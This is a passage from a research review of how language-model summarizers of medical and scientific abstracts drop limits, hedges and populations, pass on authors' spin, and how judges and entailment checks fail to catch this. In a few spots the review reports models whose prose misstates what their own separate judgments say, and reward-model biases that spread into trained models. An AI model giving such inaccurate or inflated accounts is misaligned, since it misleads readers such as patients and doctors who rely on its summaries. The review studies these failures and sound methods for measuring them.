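Human votes are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as substitutes, according to Bharadwaj and colleagues. In the survey, 220 people chose "this study suggests" and 19 chose the bare generic. If those were training votes, the Bradley–Terry gap would be ln(220/19), or about 2.4 in favour of the cautious wording. ChatGPT-5 chose the cautious wording 24 times and the generic 26 times, a gap of 0.08 in favour of the generic. Replacing the people with ChatGPT-5 would remove the strong preference for caution, and with β = 0.1 the remaining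 gap would take a summarizer from even odds to 69% generics. The effect depends heavily on which model is the judge, since DeepSeek chose the cautious wording 28 times and the generic twice, and would have kept the preference for caution.

This is an illustration, because answering a survey question is not the same as grading summaries. But an error shared by all of a judge's votes is harder to remove than disagreement among people, whose different preferences partly cancel out. A judge biased towards generics would also favour a summarizer that already writes them, and its votes would not reveal the problem.

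Model judges do better when the task makes them look at content. Liu and colleagues also had the five models rate the summaries for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, with no model rating its own work. These judges ranked the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than the human annotators did. A model judge can therefore recognize a more faithful summary under some conditions. Liu and colleagues did not test the narrower question of whether a judge would notice a missing "26-week".

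### Is preference training the cause?

There is fair evidence that preference training makes models sound more certain when they answer questions. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models at different stages of training. The base model and the fine-tuned model used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the preference-trained model did the reverse. Leng and colleagues found that two preference-trained models gave mostly high confidence scores on a test of common sense, while their versions before preference training gave a wider range.

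Leng and colleagues also came closest to isolating the reward model's role, by training models on the same prompts with either an ordinary reward model or one corrected to prefer high confidence only for good answers. With the corrected reward model, the trained models' stated confidence better matched their accuracy. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, also found that correcting a reward model made the models trained with it less wordy and less prone to flattery. A bias in the reward can therefore spread to the trained model. Neither experiment measured the scope or certainty of summaries.

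No one appears to have compared base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model on the same summaries. Belem and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show which training stage produced the tendency to raise certainty. The 2025 study of generalization, which tested ten models, can't show this either.

Other explanations fit the summaries about as well, including style learned in pretraining, imitation of human abstracts and the loss of hedges when a model shortens a text. Peters and colleagues add that developers may train models to trust scientific sources to limit misinformation, which could make the models accept a paper's claims too readily. These causes can also combine. If pretraining already makes "helps" the more likely wording, preference training needs to shift the probabilities only slightly to produce the broader claim.

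Preference training doesn't inevitably produce confident prose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.3 had both been through it, yet they generalized at very different rates, and the newer GPT-6 Astra sometimes hedges too much. The effect of preference training probably depends on what the raters or judges reward.

An inexpensive experiment would help show whether preference training makes models drop the limits on a claim. It would give the same abstracts to versions of an open model from successive training stages and count the limits that each version keeps. Leng and colleagues used two suitable pairs of public models, and the experiment could include a base model if the prompt contained a few example summaries. If preference training is the cause, most of the loss should appear at the last stage, but if the cause is style learned in pretraining, the base model should already drop the limits.

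The other experiment would measure the reward directly. Researchers could take a faithful summary, remove one limit at a time (the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks, the word "may") and see how the score of an open reward model changes. For comparison, they should also remove unimportant phrases of the same length, to separate the effect of broader claims from the effect of brevity. A higher score for the version without the placebo would be the first direct evidence that a reward model favours wider scope in a summary.

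## What should a summarizer do when the abstract is already spun?

A summarizer should first give the result for the trial's primary outcome and then the authors' conclusion, attributed to them. A summary that gives only the conclusion passes on any spin in it. Under this rule, the model doesn't have to decide whether an abstract contains spin, a judgment that models often get wrong. Nobody appears to have tested the rule.

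### Faithful to the conclusion or to the results

The breast cancer abstract quoted earlier, which Yun and colleagues reproduce, shows how far an abstract's conclusion can diverge from its results. The trial compared fulvestrant with anastrozole in 400 postmenopausal women whose cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. For the primary outcome, time until the cancer progressed again, the hazard ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43). The estimated rate of progression was about 8% lower on fulvestrant, but the data were compatible with anything from 26% lower to 14% higher. Tumours responded in 17.5% of patients in both groups. Fulvestrant did significantly better on one secondary outcome, the duration of response. The authors concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" as anastrozole, with the results slightly in its favour.

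A model could summarize the abstract as "Fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole in postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had progressed on tamoxifen." That sentence keeps the population, the comparator and the past tense, and matches the abstract's conclusion. But a patient would conclude that fulvestrant is at least as good as the older drug, which the abstract does not establish. To show that one drug is no worse than another, researchers decide in advance how large a disadvantage they would accept and test whether the data rule it out. The abstract mentions no such margin.

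The neutral rewrite of the abstract is also an imperfect standard, because "was not more effective" rules out an advantage that the confidence interval still allows. "The trial did not show a significant difference in time to progression" would be more accurate.

The rewrite also contains results that the original abstract left out, such as the similar death rates in the two groups (35.4% and 33.5%). A summarizer that has only the original abstract can correct its emphasis but cannot add the missing results.

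### How strongly spin affects models

Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the 30 pairs of spun and neutral abstracts. Seven were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other 15 were open, including seven specialized in biomedicine. All the abstracts came from cancer trials with no significant result on any primary outcome, and labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drug names.

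When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. The biomedical models did no better than the general open models.

The models then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun version than for the neutral one. When clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question in an earlier experiment, the difference was only 0.71. Every model had a larger difference than the experts, from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Recognizing spin did not prevent the effect, since even Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the spun versions 2.50 points higher.

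Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the two versions sometimes report different results. In one pair on cervical lesion screening, the spun version gives a favourable result for a subgroup of women (p = 0.035, one-sided), and the neutral version gives the result for all the women (p = 0.143). Someone who reads only the spun version has some reason to be more optimistic. But the experts reacted much less to the same pairs. They also rated the spun studies as less rigorous and less important than the neutral ones, so they may have noticed that something was wrong.

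### Plain-language summaries carry the spin on

Yun and colleagues also had all 22 models explain each abstract in language a fifth grader could understand. Three models then rated the treatment's benefit from these explanations alone. The gap between spun and neutral versions was almost the same as when those three models had read the abstracts themselves:

| Model giving the ratings | Gap from abstracts | Gap from plain-language summaries |
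|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

By this measure, simplifying an abstract neither removed the spin nor added to it. But the researchers leave open whether models amplify spin, and no laypeople rated the summaries.

The published examples show that spin can remain even when a summary includes the disappointing result. One trial tested a treatment after surgery or radiosurgery for brain tumours. OpenBioLLM's summary of the spun abstract mentions that patients did not live longer or stay independent longer, but it ends with the lower risk of the tumours returning. Its summary of the neutral abstract ends by saying that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes. Both summaries include the main facts and differ mostly in emphasis.

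A summary can also contradict itself. When Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B explained a spun abstract about children with leukaemia, it wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived", then a few sentences later called the treatment "a good thing for survival".

### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways to make the models' benefit ratings less sensitive to spin. In the first, the prompt defined spin, told the model whether the abstract contained it, and advised more skepticism if it did. The second was the same but used the model's own earlier verdict, right or wrong. The third asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then give its rating in the same answer. These are the gaps between spun and neutral versions, in points:

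| Model | No added instruction | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |

Oddly, asking models to detect spin first worked better than giving them the correct label. The models' own verdicts were wrong about a third of the time, so the improvement can't come only from recognizing spin. Perhaps the question makes a model attend more closely to the results. Or it may make the model rate every abstract lower, which would also narrow the gap between spun and neutral versions, because ratings near zero have little room to differ. For the cervical screening pair, GPT-4o mini's ratings fell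 from 7 to 4 for the spun version and from 3 to 2 for the neutral one, so most of the correction was to the spun version. But AlpaCare 7B overcorrected and rated the spun versions 1.29 points lower than the neutral ones.

The experiment also could not show whether these prompts make models dismiss treatments that work, because every abstract came from a trial with a null result. A model that rejected every claim of benefit would have done well.

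The results were weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts with spin, from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions the human editors had used for the cancer abstracts. Average detection fell to 60%. The gap was 1.99 points without any added instruction, 1.05 with the correct label and 2.00 with the model's own label, which gave no benefit. Detecting spin first still helped, but less than before. The smaller initial gap may mean that GPT-4o left some of the spin in.

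These tests all measured how models interpret an abstract, and no one appears to have tested the same prompts on the summaries models write. The benefit may not carry over, because a skeptical model can lower a rating without explaining why, but in a summary it has to choose what to write instead of the authors' conclusion. It might give the primary result, or it might just add a vague warning and leave the slanted account unchanged.

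The 30 pairs would be enough for a first test. Models would summarize both versions in each pair, with and without the instruction to detect spin first, and laypeople would read the summaries and rate the treatment's benefit. The test should also include sound abstracts of trials in which the treatment worked, to count how often the instruction makes a summary too negative.

### Do newer models still respond to confident wording?

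Yun and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with current ones. The closest recent evidence, from studies in which models review machine-learning papers, is mixed.

Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions twice, once more confidently and once more cautiously, without changing their content. Six models then reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two versions of the remaining papers received equal scores.

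The average effect on these three models was small, between 0.1 and 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and seems to be mainly a penalty for heavy hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all three models gave lower scores when hedges were added to the confident versions. Spin differs from hedging because it usually works by choosing which results to emphasize.

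*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) comes closer to testing selective reporting. Its researchers deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers, and compared the effect on the models' scores with that of deleting background text of the same length. The scores should have risen if the models rewarded selective reporting, but they fell slightly, by 1.1 percentile points for two GPT-6 models and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and both changes could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but the models read whole papers, which still contained much of the evidence after the deletions, and an abstract contains far less evidence to check a claim against.

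### The risk of accusing a sound abstract

A summarizer needs a reliable way to detect spin before it can warn readers about it. GPT-4 Turbo came close in one test. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave the model a definition of spin and a list of its types. The model then judged each of 60 abstracts four times. These abstracts came from the earlier experiment with experts and were the same kind of material that Yun and colleagues used. The model caught all the spun abstracts and correctly judged 91% of the neutral ones to be free of spin. It also flagged 44.6% of 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals, though Perlis warns that this may be an overestimate.

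How many warnings are false depends on how common spin is. If p is the share of abstracts with spin, t the share of those that the detector catches, and s the share of sound abstracts that it clears, then

share of warnings that are false = (1 − s)(1 − p) / (tp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to the rates given earlier, about 60% for null trials and perhaps 16% for trials in general. Its second row assumes that the average model in the study by Yun and colleagues was equally good at recognizing spun and neutral abstracts.

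| Detector | False warnings if 60% have spin | False warnings if 16% have spin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (t = 100%, s = 91%) | 6% | 32% |
| Average of 22 models (t = s = 67%) | 25% | 72% |

If people used even the better detector on every trial they wanted summarized, about a third of its warnings would be wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the neutral abstracts in the test came from null trials, with the spin edited out, so the test didn't measure how often the detector would flag an abstract that correctly reports a real benefit.

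A narrower question gives an answer that is easier to check. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome, once using the conclusion alone and once using the title and full abstract. If a model answers yes from the conclusion but not from the title and full abstract, the conclusion may be misleading.

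OpenAI's o1 was right for 92% of the trials when it saw only the conclusion and for 97% when it saw everything. Its answer changed from success to failure for ten trials. In six of them the conclusion didn't mention the primary outcome, in one it reported an improvement only in a subgroup, and in one it mixed primary and secondary outcomes. The other two conclusions were clear about which treatment was better, but o1 didn't realize that it was the control treatment, so warnings about those two would have been unfair.

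The method probably also misses a lot of spin. The ten trials make up less than a tenth of the 104 that failed to meet their primary outcome, and human auditors usually report far higher rates of spin. Koechli and colleagues conclude that the method could help editors and reviewers but should not run without human oversight.

The October 2026 study by Ajdovec and colleagues, described earlier, adds little up-to-date evidence, because the work dates from 2024/25 and used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Its best system missed about a fifth of the pairs in which the reported outcome matched the planned one. A tool that flagged each of these pairs as a changed outcome would cast suspicion on honest authors. The models' explanations were valuable in more than half of cases, but about one in ten contained invented content, which could make a false accusation more convincing.

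A detector of overreaching claims may do better if it first collects the facts that would justify an objection. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that write and check papers, includes an agent that lists what a study did not test, then examines each sentence that touches on those points or makes a universal claim. With the list, it caught four of five overreaching sentences instead of three, and raised no more false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the approach works, because the developers wrote the rules after seeing the answers for the five papers used in the test.

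### Would the full text help?

Clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article, according to a study that Yun and colleagues cite. A model that can't get past a paywall also has to rely on the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, May 2026) examined what such a model might miss, using about 14,000 articles from eight journals of one publisher. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read each article and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

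In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion section. They were strongest in the abstract in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and in the conclusions in some others. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. A model that sees only abstracts may therefore adopt more confidence than the authors express in their discussion sections.

This does not show that the abstracts were spun. Authors are expected to list limitations in the discussion section, and an abstract can be firm because the evidence is strong. The model also had the whole article when it rated each section, so the study did not test what it would have concluded from the abstract alone. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, arguing that what matters here is how models read the text.

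In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined nearly 99,000 articles submitted to a British research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to those whose abstracts contained phrases such as "the first attempt". Those articles may have been more original, but a model cannot verify that from the abstract alone. Using the full text does not always help. Kousha and Thelwall cite work in which models predicted research quality about as well from abstracts as from full papers, possibly because the extra detail made the task harder.

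The full text makes it possible to measure how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. For *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers, along with the passages, tables and figures relevant to each claim. Eight models scored every claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the reviewers' comments on the paper. On 30 claims, agreement with two human experts was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. A graded score suits the problem better than a label of "spin" or "no spin" because authors often exceed their evidence only slightly. It is unknown whether the method works for medical trials.

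For a trial, the public registry entry may be more useful than the article's discussion, which can also contain spin. The entry lists the primary outcome and often the results, without the authors' concluding paragraph. When Williams tested models on summarizing such entries, selective reporting was a minor problem, with an average score of 2.71 out of 3. But the models still added unsupported claims, so a summary can contain spin even when the authors' spin has been removed from the source.

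### What to tell the reader

A summarizer could silently replace a spun conclusion with one that fits the results. This would protect readers when the model was right, but they couldn't tell from the summary when it was wrong. They would also mistake the new conclusion for the authors' own, and a doctor who later quoted the summary would attribute to the authors a view they never expressed.

Flagging the abstract as spun is more transparent, but it accuses the authors, and the error rates above are too high for a routine warning. The word "spin" also suggests intent, which no model can infer from an abstract.

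Reporting both the result and the conclusion avoids these problems. For the breast cancer trial, a summary could read:

> In 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer, time to progression did not differ significantly between fulvestrant and anastrozole (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). Responses lasted longer with fulvestrant. The authors concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole.

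Every statement in this summary comes from the abstract, and a reader can see that the conclusion is more favourable than the main result. The same format does no harm to a sound abstract, because the result and the conclusion will agree. Requesting this format would take two more sentences in the prompt suggested earlier for summarizing a trial abstract: "Begin with the result for the primary outcome, including its numbers. Then give the authors' conclusion and attribute it to them."

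The format makes the summary longer, and laypeople may not know how to interpret a confidence interval or may simply trust the authors' conclusion. For them, a summarizer could write that the trial "did not show that either drug delayed the cancer longer than the other". It could also point out a specific mismatch that the reader can check, such as "the conclusion does not mention the main outcome". This is safer than giving a general verdict.

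If the abstract doesn't report a result for the primary outcome, the summarizer should say so, and should look for the result in the registry or the article if it has access to either. It should give the authors' conclusion to a user who asks for it, but start with the result when the user asks whether the drug works.

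## Can an entailment check catch a widened claim?

An entailment check can catch a summary that adds a claim, such as calling a treatment "safe" when the source doesn't, but it often passes a summary that leaves out a limit. A past-tense sentence without its dose or duration still follows from the sentence that included them. Generics are harder to check because nobody has settled when they are true. A second check, of whether the source sentence follows from the summary, should find many of the missing limits, though no one appears to have tested it on research summaries.

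### How the check works

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. To check a summary for entailment, a system splits it into separate claims and looks for the source passage relevant to each. A checker, usually a language model, then decides whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The system revises or deletes any claim that its passage does not entail.

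Here is the check, done by hand, on LLaMA's summary of the dulaglutide trial:

| Claim about young people with type 2 diabetes | Does the investigators' conclusion entail it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide is safe | no | the conclusion contains nothing about safety |
| Dulaglutide is a treatment option | no | going from a result to its use requires other premises |
| Dulaglutide is effective at improving blood sugar control | unclear | the trial had two doses, a placebo and a 26-week limit, and "is effective" has none of them |

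A system might delete the first two claims and rewrite the third as "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes." The conclusion entails that sentence, so it passes the check, but it omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the result for BMI.

### When widening is a logical error

Whether a writer can validly widen the group depends on the quantifier. "Some older patients improved" entails "some patients improved", because the older patients who improved are patients. "All older patients improved" does not entail "all patients improved", because a younger patient may not have improved.

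| Quantifier | From "older patients" to "patients" | From "patients" to "older patients" |
|---|---|---|
| some | valid | invalid |
| all | invalid | valid |
| no | invalid | valid |
| most, 75%, on average | invalid | invalid |

Most trial results belong in the last row because they compare averages or rates between groups. The enoxaparin result for people with osteoarthritis therefore does not entail the same result for everyone who has a hip or knee replaced, and a good checker should reject the wider claim.

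Replacing one quantifier with another follows similar rules. The *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) notes that "most students passed the exam" entails "some students passed the exam", but not the reverse. A checker should therefore catch a summary that changes "some" to "most" and pass one that changes "most" to "some", even though the second change loses information.

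Dropping a detail about what happened differs from dropping one about the group, because the shorter sentence can still follow from the original. "The drug lowered blood sugar over 26 weeks" entails "the drug lowered blood sugar", just as "she walked slowly" entails "she walked", so a checker would be wrong to reject the shorter sentence. Negation reverses this. "BMI did not change over 26 weeks" does not entail "BMI did not change", because BMI could have changed later.

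An entailment check should also catch a summary that drops a hedge, because "the drug may help" does not entail "the drug helps". However, a summary that adds a needless hedge passes, because in strict logic "the drug helps" entails "the drug may help".

### Generics have no settled verdict

A generic statement has no quantifier to look up in the table, and frequency alone does not determine whether people accept it. People accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes.

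Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, build on an earlier experiment that explained such judgments with two ratings. Prevalence, P, is how likely a member of the group is to have the property, from 0 to 100. Cue validity, C, is how likely something with the property is to belong to the group, from −3 to 3. For generics that attribute a property to a group, people's acceptance, also from −3 to 3, was roughly

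A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

At a prevalence of 10, A is −1.41 if C is 0 and 0.71 if C is 2. So people can accept a generic that is true of few members of a group, such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", if the property is a good sign of the group. At a prevalence of 90, the two values are 1.79 and 2.31, so cue validity matters much less.

By the same reasoning, readers might accept "drug X cures disease Y" when the drug cures one patient in ten, if hardly anything else cures the disease. A patient who took the sentence to mean that the drug usually works would be badly misled.

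Abassy and colleagues tested twelve models and found that they combined the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. The strongest influence was whether the models judged the statement to be true. That is a problem for a checker, which has to decide whether a source supports a statement. A model that already judges "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to be true might approve the sentence as a summary of one small trial in older men. The experiment gave the models no source text, so this risk is an inference.

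Translating the generic into a quantified sentence first does not solve the problem. Abassy and colleagues cite work arguing that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning. For example, "dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes" could refer to all such patients, which the trial does not entail, or to some of them, which it probably does. If the sentence means that the drug typically works, the answer depends on how well the trial's patients represent others. Two checkers can therefore disagree about the claim without either making a logical mistake.

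An entailment check can also miss a widened claim when the source uses a generic, such as "patients improve", which allows for exceptions. Many of the models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested read generics as claims about every member of a group. A checker that did the same would let a summary turn "patients improve" into "all patients improve". Prompting the checker to reason step by step may not help. Such prompting lowered accuracy by 11% on average among models that answered more than 75% of the default-reasoning questions correctly without it.

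A checker could avoid the question by rejecting any generic in the summary unless the source contains the same generic about the same group. This stricter rule would also reject harmless sentences, such as DeepSeek's present-tense version of the bariatric surgery result. That seems acceptable for a medical summary, since changing the tense usually fixes the sentence.

### How well do checkers detect lost limits?

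No recent test gives separate detection rates for lost quantifiers, populations, tenses and hedges, and the best-known older tools were not built to produce them. SummaC (2022) compared sentences of the summary with sentences of the source, FActScore (2023) measured the share of small facts that a reference text supported, and MiniCheck (2024) gave a yes or no on whether the whole source supported each summary sentence. Developers still use MiniCheck. *PrefixNLI* (2025) scored summaries with a version of it and described that version as the state of the art.

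A high pass rate on an entailment check is weak evidence that summaries keep the limits on the source's claims. Jang and colleagues checked one-sentence summaries from five models against the abstracts and found that the abstracts entailed 89% to 95% of them. But those summaries are only about 20 words long, and a sentence that short can follow from an abstract while omitting nearly every condition in it.

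Liu and colleagues, who compared human and model summaries, write that entailment-based checks detect coarse errors, such as a swapped name or a flipped negation. They say that shifts in quantity, reversed causes and reordered events are still hard to detect reliably.

The most relevant recent test on medical text comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and support every claim with word-for-word quotes. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none, and classified what was missing. Adding up the results for the 14 models gives 3,145 claims whose quotes fell short:

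| What went wrong | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim added something that the quotes lacked | 2,725 | 87% |
| It made a recommendation stronger, such as "must" for "should" | 293 | 9% |
| It widened the population | 115 | 4% |
| It turned an association into a cause | 12 | under 1% |

The judge's verdicts on support agreed well with those of two people, at 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But that comparison covered only 70 claims and did not test the four categories separately. The table also doesn't show how many widened claims the judge wrongly passed, so widening may be rarer than other faults or harder for the judge to detect.

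The check can catch a detail that a claim adds to its quote, but it may miss one that the claim leaves out. In one claim, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the judge correctly objected that the quote did not mention 12 weeks. If the quote had given a starting week and the claim had omitted it, the claim could have passed.

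The choice of passage to check a claim against matters as much as the choice of judge. Opus 5's quotes fully supported only 37% of its claims, but the share rose to 85% when the judge also searched the guideline sections the model had read. Much of the apparent overreach was therefore poor quotation. An abstract is short enough for a checker to read in full, which removes this source of false alarms.

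Checkers can do very well on errors that researchers plant. *ScientistCrew* tested its auditor on six claims in a finished paper that had been rewritten to exceed the evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. The auditor flagged all six in each of three runs, with only two false alarms in 57 checks of untouched claims. But it missed two of the five overreaching sentences mentioned earlier, which people had found in finished papers.

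One missed claim shows why natural errors are harder to catch. The study tested logistic regression, one kind of linear classifier, but the paper stated the result for linear classifiers in general. The auditor matched that sentence to a supported claim about logistic regression and accepted the wider wording. Without the list of supported claims, it flagged the sentence. A checker can make the same mistake with a summary if it stops once it finds a passage on the same topic.

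A list of what the study did not test helped the auditor, and even a simple program that searched for phrases from that list caught two of the five sentences. For the dulaglutide trial, the list might include "long-term", "adults" and "better than other diabetes drugs".

Language models seem to handle the logic of hedges poorly. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "might", "probably" and "must". They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer was yes and its accuracy on those whose answer was no, so a model that always answered yes would score 0. Only nine models beat chance, mainly because most leaned towards one answer. An entailment checker with this bias will miss lost hedges if it leans towards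 yes and reject good sentences if it leans towards no. The questions came from templates, so accuracy on real summaries could be better.

None of these tests isolates tense. "Was effective in this trial" does not entail "is effective", but a checker may treat the two as paraphrases. The best test would change only the verb's tense.

### Splitting can remove the limits

Splitting a summary makes errors easier to locate, but it can separate a result from its conditions. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which needs the words "In the US" to be correct. If a splitter drops those words, the limit that should be checked is missing from the checker's input.

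Splitting a claim into pieces can hide an error even when each piece keeps its wording, because every piece can be true when the whole claim is false. Suppose a summary says that some older women improved, and a splitter turns this into "some older patients improved" and "some women improved". If only older men and younger women improved, the source supports both pieces, although no older woman improved. A summary that attaches the right duration to the wrong dose can pass the check in the same way.

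Gunjal and Durrett tested the effect on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. With the smallest pieces, the checker gave the right verdict for the right person 68.7% of the time. Adding enough context to identify the person raised this to between 73.4% and 76.2%, depending on the method. On unsupported claims, accuracy rose from 22.4% to at most 38.8%, so the checker still got most of them wrong. The test concerned ambiguous names, and it is unknown whether a missing population or dose does as much harm.

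Adding too much context also creates a problem. If a piece contains several facts, one minor error makes the whole piece fail, and the result doesn't show what to repair. In a controlled test, Gunjal and Durrett found this problem in 1.7% to 9.6% of claims. They recommend adding only what a reader needs to interpret the claim on its own.

Too little splitting can also let errors through. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that some claims with several parts passed even though the evidence supported only some of those parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each piece has its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but can make checking worse without these. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees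 that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the pieces of a split claim to find evidence, then scores that evidence against the full claim. For a trial summary, a simpler safeguard is to split the summary only between results. The blood sugar result, with its population, doses, comparator and duration, would be one claim, and the BMI result another.

### A conclusion can overreach when its parts are supported

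A checker that looks for support may stop once it finds some and miss evidence against the claim. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore* that earlier measures count a claim as supported if any document supports it. Their method labels each claim against every document separately and reports the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. In their worked example, all six claims in an answer have at least one supporting document, so an older measure would give the answer a perfect score, even though four of the claims also have a contradicting document.

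The method correctly identified whether the documents conflicted in 93% of 2,293 test cases, but its scores depend on how sentences are split into claims. A sentence that states a rule with its exceptions may be treated as one qualified claim or as several unqualified ones. The second split makes it look as if the writer left out the exceptions.

Even within a single abstract, a checker that looks for support for "fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole" will find it in the authors' conclusion and may never check the confidence interval that undercuts the claim. A check on a trial summary should therefore also compare each conclusion with the result for the primary outcome.

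Other conclusions overreach without contradicting the source. An abstract might report that a drug lowered blood sugar and that its side effects were mostly mild. A summary could repeat both points correctly, then conclude that the drug is "a safe and effective treatment option". A checker that approved this conclusion because both points were correct would miss the added judgment. Singha Roy and colleagues designed SmoothScore, described earlier, because yes-or-no checks of individual claims miss such conclusions.

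### Keep the checking separate from the writing

A model can judge a source correctly and still write a misleading answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers. The papers had appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results, so the questions were open as far as the models could find out. Zyskind asked six models, in an ordinary request, whether anyone had studied each question. The models also had to answer yes or no in a fresh session with the same retrieved papers.

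GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Most of its other answers called the question open but said earlier work had covered most of it. For the other five models, these two figures differed by 30 to 62 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol, for example, told a researcher that a question had been "substantially" studied, but answered no when it had to choose between yes and no.

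The models' separate judgments were right 89% to 99% of the time on a mixture of studied and open questions, so a tendency to say no does not explain them. The ordinary answers were also much clearer when someone had already studied the question. With the relevant paper available, 88% to 100% of them acknowledged it plainly.

The models also exaggerated how much the cited papers covered, which is close to widening a claim. In one set of questions, Zyskind changed two parts of a published study's question or moved it to a distant field. Three models made 138 false claims that a cited paper nearly answered these questions. When the models checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 120 of those claims. They kept 230 of 245 correct claims that a paper nearly answered a question, where the question differed from the published study's in only one part.

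Zyskind then built new answers from these separate results using a fixed template, with no model writing the final text. The template states the yes-or-no judgment, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered and lists the other papers as related work. It raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open from 8% to 95%. In a second test, where all six models had the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to begin with their judgment raised it only to 63%, because the paragraphs that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

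This suggests that a summarizer may be able to identify a limit when asked about it and still leave it out of its prose. A developer could have the model extract the population, treatment, dose, comparator, duration and result in one session, check each against the abstract in another, and put them into a fixed sentence:

> In [population], [treatment and dose] [result] compared with [comparator] over [duration].

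An empty slot would be easy to notice, unlike a phrase missing from fluent prose. But the sentence would read less well, and some studies would not fit it.

The method depends on accurate judgments, because a template prints a wrong judgment as clearly as a right one. With shared papers, Claude Fable 5.1 judged only 82% of the open questions correctly, and 82% of its rebuilt answers called them open. Zyskind also used AI models to label the answers, and studied questions about prior research, not summaries. Whether the gap is as large for a dose or a duration remains to be tested.

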